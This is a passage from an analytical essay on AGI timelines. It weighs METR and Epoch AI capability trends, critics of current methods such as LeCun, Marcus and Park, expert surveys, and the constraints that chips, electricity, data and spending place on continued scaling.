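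ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Allowing for their uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

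The biggest difficulty is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR needs some tasks that a model fails, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The full title of METR's next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure".

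### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on a single scale, choosing the values that best explain the scores. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets a high rating even if it was never tested on the easy ones.

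Epoch AI puts the best model's score on this scale at about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It found that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is three doublings a year, or one every four months, which falls between METR's fast and slow estimates. The two measures are not independent, since both consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark.

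METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that the rate rose again. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying both public and unreleased models. Anthropic's own version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

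Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

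Nobody has established what score on the index, or what time horizon, a machine would need to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A straight line on either chart can therefore show that models are improving quickly, but not how far they have to go.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Forecasters often supply their own finishing line, such as a task that takes a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, the number of doublings needed is

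log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

Its 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, and from there the same target is 5.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50 percent success | Month-long tasks at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months (the index and the rule of thumb) | 14 months | 22 months |
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 24 months | 38 months |

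Counting from spring 2026, the middle column gives dates from early 2027 to spring 2028. The arithmetic is simple, and it leaves out a great deal:

- At 50 percent success, half the month-long attempts fail, and someone has to find out which half.
- METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. They come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of the work and not just whether it passed the tests.
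- The human times come from people new to the task. Someone who knows the project would often need less time, so a month in METR's terms may be only a week or two of an experienced employee's work.
- The starting point is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the target is one doubling closer, and every date in the middle column moves forward by between three and seven months.
- A month-long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count, because a thousand people could do them at once.
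- The tasks are nearly all in computing. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

A machine that reached this line would therefore be a very capable programmer, but not necessarily AGI.

### Measurements on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do their own staff's work, which partly addresses the complaint about clean tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026 estimates that, between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, with the agents completing 79 percent of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent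 of those in writing code for the systems that run the models.

Naam thinks such figures refute the famous charts. He calculates that the longest real tasks on which models succeed 80 percent of the time are only about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the Epoch index imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

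OpenAI's numbers partly support him. If we draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be a doubling time of about a year and a half. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

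If each rate continued, the agents would complete half of month-long tasks by about the middle of 2029, but 80 percent of them only after about fifteen years. Four percentages are weak evidence for either date, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI's two groups cover. The calculation mainly shows how much a forecast can depend on the chosen success rate. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a company that can easily check the work, but even 80 percent is too low for a surgeon or a bank.

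### When trends last and when they end

The general case for extending a trend is that doing so has often worked better than listing obstacles. Karnofsky (2025) recalls in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade ago, anyone could name simple things that people could do and machines could not, such as recognising an object in a picture. Since then, many prominent claims about what machines cannot do have failed quickly. Even people who expect fast progress have underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

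Some technological trends have lasted for decades. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The trend held for more than fifty years, though Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with this trend.

Other trends on the same chips slowed sharply. Intel's processors went from 2 million cycles a second in 1974 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Then the heat became unmanageable, and the fastest desktop chips today run at about 6 billion. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helped only with work that programmers could divide up. Costs can also end a trend before it reaches a physical limit. Airliners have hardly become faster since about 1960, apart from Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003 because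 it was too expensive to keep flying. The growth of AI depends on compute, spending and electrical power, which can't keep multiplying at recent rates forever.

In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last when we know only its age. If we observe it at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least another *y* years after *x* years is *x* / (*x* + *y*). METR's trend was about seven years old in spring 2026, so the chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78 percent. The faster trend since 2024 was a little over two years old and has about a 73 percent chance of lasting the ten months that its extrapolation needs. These figures are crude, because people notice a trend when it is impressive and not at random moments. But they suggest taking the dates in the table above seriously without relying on them.

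The data so far can't rule out a ceiling that is still some way off. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, whose early part looks exponential. If the horizon had a ceiling of 160 hours, just short of a working month, then at 16 hours it would be only about 10 percent below the exponential path. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to detect that difference. METR says it does not fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Both are good reasons, but they support using the exponential to summarize past growth more than to forecast future growth.

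Some forecasters think the trend will bend upwards instead. A machine as good as the people METR hires should succeed as often as they do on tasks of any length, so its time horizon, measured against theirs, would be infinite. An exponential eventually passes every finite length but never becomes infinite, so if AGI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, or the measure must stop being useful. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date.

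For the strong form to be true, the trend has to continue for several more doublings, the gains have to carry over from tasks that a program can grade to the rest of human work, and models have to succeed reliably, not just occasionally. The trend is likely enough to continue over the next year or two that governments and companies should plan for it. OpenAI's figures are encouraging about whether the gains carry over but discouraging about reliability. The weak form does not need any of these to happen soon. It fails only if every method people ever find hits a barrier or ceiling below human level. The trends cannot rule that out, but the existence of the brain makes it hard to believe that physics sets the limit.

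## The view that present methods lack something essential

Even if physics allows a machine to match a person, today's methods may not be able to produce one. Several prominent researchers accept that the brain is a physical system and expect engineers to equal it one day, but they think present methods lack an essential ingredient. In their view, more data and more chips will lead to better products but never to AGI.

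The critics usually take "present methods" to mean training a large neural network to predict text, rewarding it for good answers, and then releasing it with its weights frozen. They object to different parts of this process, so a change that satisfies one critic may not satisfy another.

### Bodies and skills

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of the objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Programs of that time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and Dreyfus thought that human expertise works differently. An experienced driver brakes for a ball in the road before thinking about it, and a chess master notices two or three good moves without examining thousands of bad ones. Dreyfus argued that people acquire such skills because they have bodies and needs that make some things matter more than others. He thought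 a list of rules could not replace these skills, because every rule has exceptions and the machine would need further rules to recognise those.

Dreyfus observed in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to one, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, nearly the opposite of how Dreyfus thought masters play. He was more right about AI as a whole. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can, and programs built on hand-written rules came nowhere near that.

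Much of the original argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because they learn without hand-written rules. In 1992 Dreyfus answered that a network would need something like a human body and human needs before it could generalise as people do. Chatbots have neither, yet they handle unfamiliar questions far better than his answer implies.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a newer version of this objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The usual definition of AGI covers cognitive tasks but not physical or social abilities. Mitchell doubts that cognition can be separated from these abilities, because human reasoning seems to depend on the body, emotions and other people. If she is right, a machine without these things should often miss the idea behind a problem and rely on surface patterns.

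She and her colleagues tested this with puzzles about coloured grids, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". In 2023 people solved 91 percent of them and GPT-4 solved 33 percent. Two years later the best reasoning models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their accuracy fell sharply when they received images. Mitchell's team also asked the models to state the rules they had used, and found that they relied on shortcuts much more often than people did. So the difference Mitchell was looking for remained even where the scores matched. If intelligence is defined as performance, a shortcut matters only when it gives the wrong answer, as it is likely to do when the puzzles change.

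### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, names a more specific ingredient. He wants machines to have a world model, a learned component that predicts what state the world will be in after an action:

next state = *F*(current state, action)

A machine with a good *F* can plan. It imagines several sequences of actions, predicts the states that each would lead to, and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost:

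cost(state 1) + cost(state 2) + … + cost(state *T*)

A robot moving a full cup would discard any plan that it predicts would end with the cup on the floor, make the first movement of the best plan, look again, and replan. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that the model should predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and a driver doesn't need to.

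Such a model would have to learn from video and other sensory data. In April 2026 LeCun told an audience that the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He has a stake in the question, because he left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI, reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether today's models would reach human-level intelligence. People who say language models will get there usually have a stake too.

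His record as a forecaster is mixed. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots answered the question correctly within about a year. He also argued that a model that writes one word at a time must drift into nonsense. Errors compound as in the twenty-step calculation, so if each word has a 1 percent chance of being a fatal mistake, a 500-word answer has only about a 0.7 percent chance of containing none. But reasoning models can correct their mistakes, and the steady growth of METR's time horizons is hard to reconcile with his argument.

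There is also evidence that predicting symbols can produce a kind of world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of which pieces were on which squares, and when the researchers altered that record, its next moves changed to match. LeCun can fairly reply that a board with sixty-four squares is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

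His predictions about the physical world have held up better. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models succeeded "because language is easy", and offered as evidence that nobody has domestic robots or level-five cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could (Fortune, 2026). Both claims still hold in late 2026. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. The company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, and planned to have people guide it remotely through chores it didn't know.

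Robots lag behind chatbots, but LeCun's diagnosis may not be the reason. Robots are expensive, they can hurt people, and there is far less data on movement than there is text. The best support for his remedy is V-JEPA 2, a world model that his former colleagues at Meta released in 2025. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could then plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were new to them. This is a success, though the robots can do much less than a toddler can in a kitchen.

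### Symbols and variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks are bad at abstraction. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, such as 1010, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number such as 1111, a person who has seen the examples usually returns 1111, but the network tended to return 1110, because no training example had ended in 1. A person seems to learn a rule with a variable in it, "return whatever comes in", while the network had learned to copy each digit separately. Marcus proposes combining networks with explicit symbols and rules.

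Many researchers share some of this view. In a survey by AAAI (2025), the leading scientific society for AI, 61.8 percent of those who answered the question said that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level. Only a little over half of the 475 respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the sample may lean towards people who work on that topic.

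Later networks have partly overcome the copying problem. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found components in language models that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. These components work on random sequences the model has never seen, much like a rule with a variable. They emerged in training, without engineers designing them.

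Mathematics was a harder test. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems, which combined neural networks with formal logic as Marcus recommends, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

Marcus has also made predictions that anyone can check. In 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

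- follow a film and say accurately what is going on in it;
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The last prediction already looks doubtful. In 2025 the company Math Inc. used an AI agent to translate a proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem into code that a computer can check, though experts had supplied an outline. The prediction about the cook looks safe for now. Marcus's more general complaint that the models are unreliable also still seems right, at least according to OpenAI's figures for its own agents.

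### Memory and continual learning

A new employee who hears on Monday that a client hates phone calls still remembers it on Friday. A language model can store such a fact in its weights or its context window, but neither works like her memory. The weights don't change after training. The context window, the text the model can process at once, holds the current conversation and is empty at the start of the next one. Developers could keep training the weights on new facts, but this tends to damage what the model learned earlier.

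In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, and gave models' lack of continual learning as one of his main reasons. He said that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember, and that this was one of several faults that would take years to fix. He also thought little of coding agents, which he had found of limited use on a project of his own. But in January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from doing about 80 percent of his programming himself to leaving about 80 percent of it to agents. The agents had improved enormously but still lacked continual learning.

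Some people who expect AGI sooner also see memory as a possible obstacle. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and mentioned continual learning and long-term memory. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs, but in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he lists memory as a possible bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

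*Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, by the computer scientist Sangjun Park (2026), proposes an explanation for the gap. Psychologists distinguish implicit memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, from explicit memory for facts and events. People build implicit memory through repetition, but they can store an event after a single exposure, with the help of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Park argues that language models have only implicit memory, because they learn gradually from prediction errors, with changes spread across the whole network. He thinks planning, reasoning and knowing what one knows all depend on explicit memory.

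He also specifies what an artificial version would have to do. The system would represent each event by switching on a few units out of a very large number, so that different events rarely overlap. It would then strengthen the link between every pair of active units:

Δ*A*ᵢⱼ > 0 whenever units *i* and *j* are both active

Suppose a dinner by the harbour in the rain switches on units 3, 17 and 40, and the links between them strengthen. If the word "harbour" later switches on unit 17 alone, those links switch on 3 and 40 as well, and the system recovers the memory of the whole evening. It learns from a single exposure, whether or not it made a prediction error.

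Park gives examples of GPT-5 failing in ways that he thinks explicit memory would prevent. Asked to add up a row of 108 ones, it answered 120, although it got the sum right when he halved the row. It also could not consistently follow an instruction to swap the letters *a* and *e* in its replies. Developers can fix such failures by training on similar examples, but he doesn't count this as progress towards explicit memory, because it only widens the range of familiar cases. This makes the theory hard to refute, since failures support it and fixing them doesn't count against it. Park sees this difficulty and proposes a better test, which is to train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory. The test would be expensive, because somebody would have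 to remove multiplication from a large part of the written record.

A critic can also say that premise 3 requires only that a system perform well, whatever kind of memory it uses. Park answers that training by trial and error works well only where a program can easily check answers, as in mathematics. Recent progress fits this, since models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, and METR found that they did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. But developers may simply have begun with the easy cases, which would also explain the pattern.

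Unlike the biological naturalists, Park explicitly accepts substrate independence, and his proposal to copy the operations of the hippocampus relies on it.

### Whether added tools concede the point

Defenders of present methods reply that every gap the critics pointed to has been closing. Larger models learned about objects on tables, reinforcement learning improved reasoning, and added tools handled arithmetic and part of the memory problem. Critics answer that anyone who adds a tool concedes that the network alone was not enough.

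In an experiment at Apple in June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. The models did well with a few disks and failed completely with many, even when the researchers supplied the method. Critics noted that writing out thousands of moves exceeds what some models can output. A model with a programming tool can instead write a few lines of code that solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

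When models with such tools began setting records a month later, Marcus wrote that they had vindicated hybrid systems. He has a fair claim to some of the credit, since programming languages are symbolic. But the tool required no new science, and the model itself decided when to use it. People use tools too, and we don't consider an accountant less intelligent for using a spreadsheet. Premise 3 doesn't require a neural network to reach general intelligence without symbolic tools.

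Memory is the hardest case for defenders of present methods. Developers let models write notes to a file or search a database of earlier conversations. Park objects that the model must select what to write down before anybody knows what will matter, and that it has no information about what its database contains until a search retrieves it. Better notes may turn out to be enough, in which case continual learning will look like another gap that engineering closed. But if a machine needs a new way of learning, Karpathy and Park will have been right that present methods lack something essential.

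### What researchers expect

Some researchers doubt that AGI is possible, more doubt that present methods lead to it, and others doubt only that it will come soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Four of them (3.9 percent) thought that nobody could build AGI, 54 (52.4 percent) thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 must have given both of the last two answers, so a researcher can doubt present methods and still expect AGI soon. The sample is small, and it is unclear how well it represents the field.

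Three larger surveys asked about the method or the date. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the results of the AAAI question on method. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading conferences and journals, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the figures. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* regularly answers new questions.

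| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people, 67 percent of them in academia and about 20 percent students | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76 percent said unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts, fielded December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 researchers, from 19,874 invitations | When is there a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
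| The same survey | The same sample | When is there a 50 percent chance that machines could take over every occupation? | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts, including economists and policy specialists | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will they do so? | 2050 (median expert) |

The AAAI result is good evidence that academics doubted the method in early 2025, but it is unclear what they doubted. A reasoning model trained by reward might count as scaling up a current approach or as a new one, and such models had only just appeared when the researchers answered. The question also did not cover dates or whether AGI is possible.

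The AI Impacts dates conflict. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations can't sensibly be later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it 56 years later, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had a similar gap, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Either date therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded. The question about tasks also sets a higher standard than AGI does, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

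The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) of agreement by 2050. Forecasters also had to predict what their fellow panelists would say. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticises the panel's use of such wording, which could make the date later here. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2035 but expects her colleagues to argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

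Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects the opposite bias in its own sample, because staff at the leading companies, who seem to expect more from AI, now publish less at the conferences from which it drew that sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at the companies.

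Expert forecasts of AI progress have lately been too slow. The date by which AI Impacts' surveys forecast that machines would be able to do all tasks was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, a shift of nineteen years in eight. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about gold-medal performance by machines at the Mathematical Olympiad. Machines achieved this by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts in the subject 8.6 percent. But an Olympiad is a narrow test with clear answers, so errors in forecasting it are weak evidence about how long a robot cook will take.

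## What could stop progress: resources, disasters and choice

Even a method that could reach human level is useless if nobody can pay for it, or if a war or a law stops the work first. Chalmers allows for this with the words "absent defeaters", because we can't predict a nuclear war or a ban on research from facts about AI alone. He counts something as a defeater only if it stops people from using a capacity they have. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted, his conclusion would be the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

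Chalmers admits that resource limits are hard to classify. A shortage of chips or money might stop people from using a capacity they have, as a storm stops a climber who could otherwise reach the summit. Or it might mean they never had the capacity, like a climber who would need more oxygen than anybody can carry. He says the difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it does matter for premise 3, because a permanent shortage would put human-level AI out of reach.

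Slower progress is different from progress that ends. Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs, but suppose it is a thousand times what today's largest training run used. If compute grows fivefold a year, companies reach that amount in a little over four years. If it grows by 40 percent a year, they reach it in about twenty. If it levels off at a hundred times today's amount, they never reach human-level AI by adding compute.

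### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest run in that estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Chip supply is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023.

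Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while because one run uses only a small share of the installed capacity. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts that share at about 2.5 percent. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year, reaching 80 percent in 2030. In 2031, one run would need more chips than exist. With fourfold growth in training compute, the share in 2030 is still about a quarter. Several companies train models at the same time, and they need most of their chips to serve customers, so fivefold growth can last until 2030 only if manufacturers expand capacity much faster.

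Memory may be harder to expand than processors. Only three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, and the investment bank Jefferies thinks tight supply has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, thinks chips have nearly stopped improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, and that better chips hid this from AI companies for years. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but moving data between memory and the arithmetic units does not improve as quickly, so much of a chip's advertised speed goes unused. Dettmers thinks performance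 per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as calculating with 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. He expected the gains from better ways of linking chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

His title goes further than his argument about chips, because he counts physical work as part of AGI. He does not doubt that today's models are useful. A month later, he wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of his post's text, mostly from his own dictation.

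Dan Fu of the company Together AI answered that engineers waste most of the capacity they already have. According to Together AI's summary of his figures, leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical speed, and running the finished models often reaches less than 10 percent. Fu is right that this leaves room for improvement, but even perfect use of every chip would only multiply training compute by five, which is one year's growth at the recent rate.

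More recent evidence counts mildly against Dettmers's forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while the raw computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. Engineers were therefore still finding large gains beyond raw computing power. But Dettmers's forecast allowed for such gains until 2027, so it has not failed yet.

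### Electricity and data

The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites now use about a gigawatt. If that growth continues, the record would reach about 35 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is roughly New York State's peak demand. Companies could hardly get so much power in one place, so they would have to spread each training run over many sites, as Google has already done. Global electricity supply is less of a problem, since Epoch AI expects AI to use only 1 or 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030.

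Sevilla and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined limits from power, chips, data and the "latency wall". Each training step must start from the previous step's weights, and a larger network takes longer to complete a step, even if more chips share the work. They concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is four hundred times Grok 4's compute, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2025. Fivefold annual growth would require about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, eight times as much, so even this optimistic analysis implies some slowing.

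Developers may run out of public text before 2027. Epoch AI expects them to replace it with images, video and synthetic data, which models generate themselves, such as solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. Growth will last only if training on this material teaches models new and general abilities. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it might not, because reasoning training may mostly bring out what a model had already learned from text. The post also predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so repeating the gains of the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

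The philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning can replace larger training runs on text. He argued in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he calculates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer questions. A company pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", not in 2026.

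Epoch AI replied that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This mostly answers the worry that long reasoning will stay too expensive to use. It doesn't answer Ord's main point, because a company that wants a better model than last year's still has to pay for the extra compute.

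### What fivefold growth would cost

Suppose that the largest training run of 2025 cost half a billion dollars. The cost of later runs depends on how much more compute a dollar buys each year:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another LessWrong post, puts hardware gains at 1.4-fold a year. If nothing else makes compute cheaper, spending has to grow 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year to keep compute growing fivefold. Epoch AI finds that investment rose only two- to threefold a year while training compute rose four- to fivefold, so a dollar bought roughly twice as much compute each year. If Dettmers is right, a dollar will soon buy hardly any more compute than it did the year before. For simplicity, the table holds world output at its current level of about $120 trillion a year.

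| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Yearly growth in spending | Cost of the largest run in 2030 | First year above 1 percent of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | $1.6 trillion | 2030 |
| 1.4-fold (hardware alone) | 3.6-fold | $290 billion | 2032 |
| 2-fold (roughly the past rate) | 2.5-fold | $49 billion | 2034 |

One percent of world output is a huge amount to spend on one model, so fivefold growth has to end within about a decade on any of these assumptions. Even if the 2025 run had cost a tenth as much, the dates would come only one to three years later.

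But progress would not have to end with it, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The post puts this gain at about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, it makes useful compute grow about 15-fold a year, or nearly four doublings. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still supply 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold growth, or about two doublings, which is roughly half the pace. The slowdown could be worse, since Epoch AI notes some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover better algorithms.

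### Who pays

Most spending on AI pays for chips and data centres that serve customers as well as train models. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts investment by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI calculated that this spending was growing about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their businesses was growing about 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026.

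If spending grew 70 percent a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than 5 percent of world output. Vanguard's chart shows financial analysts' forecasts levelling off far lower, at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But their recent forecasts have been too low. Between January and July 2026, their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

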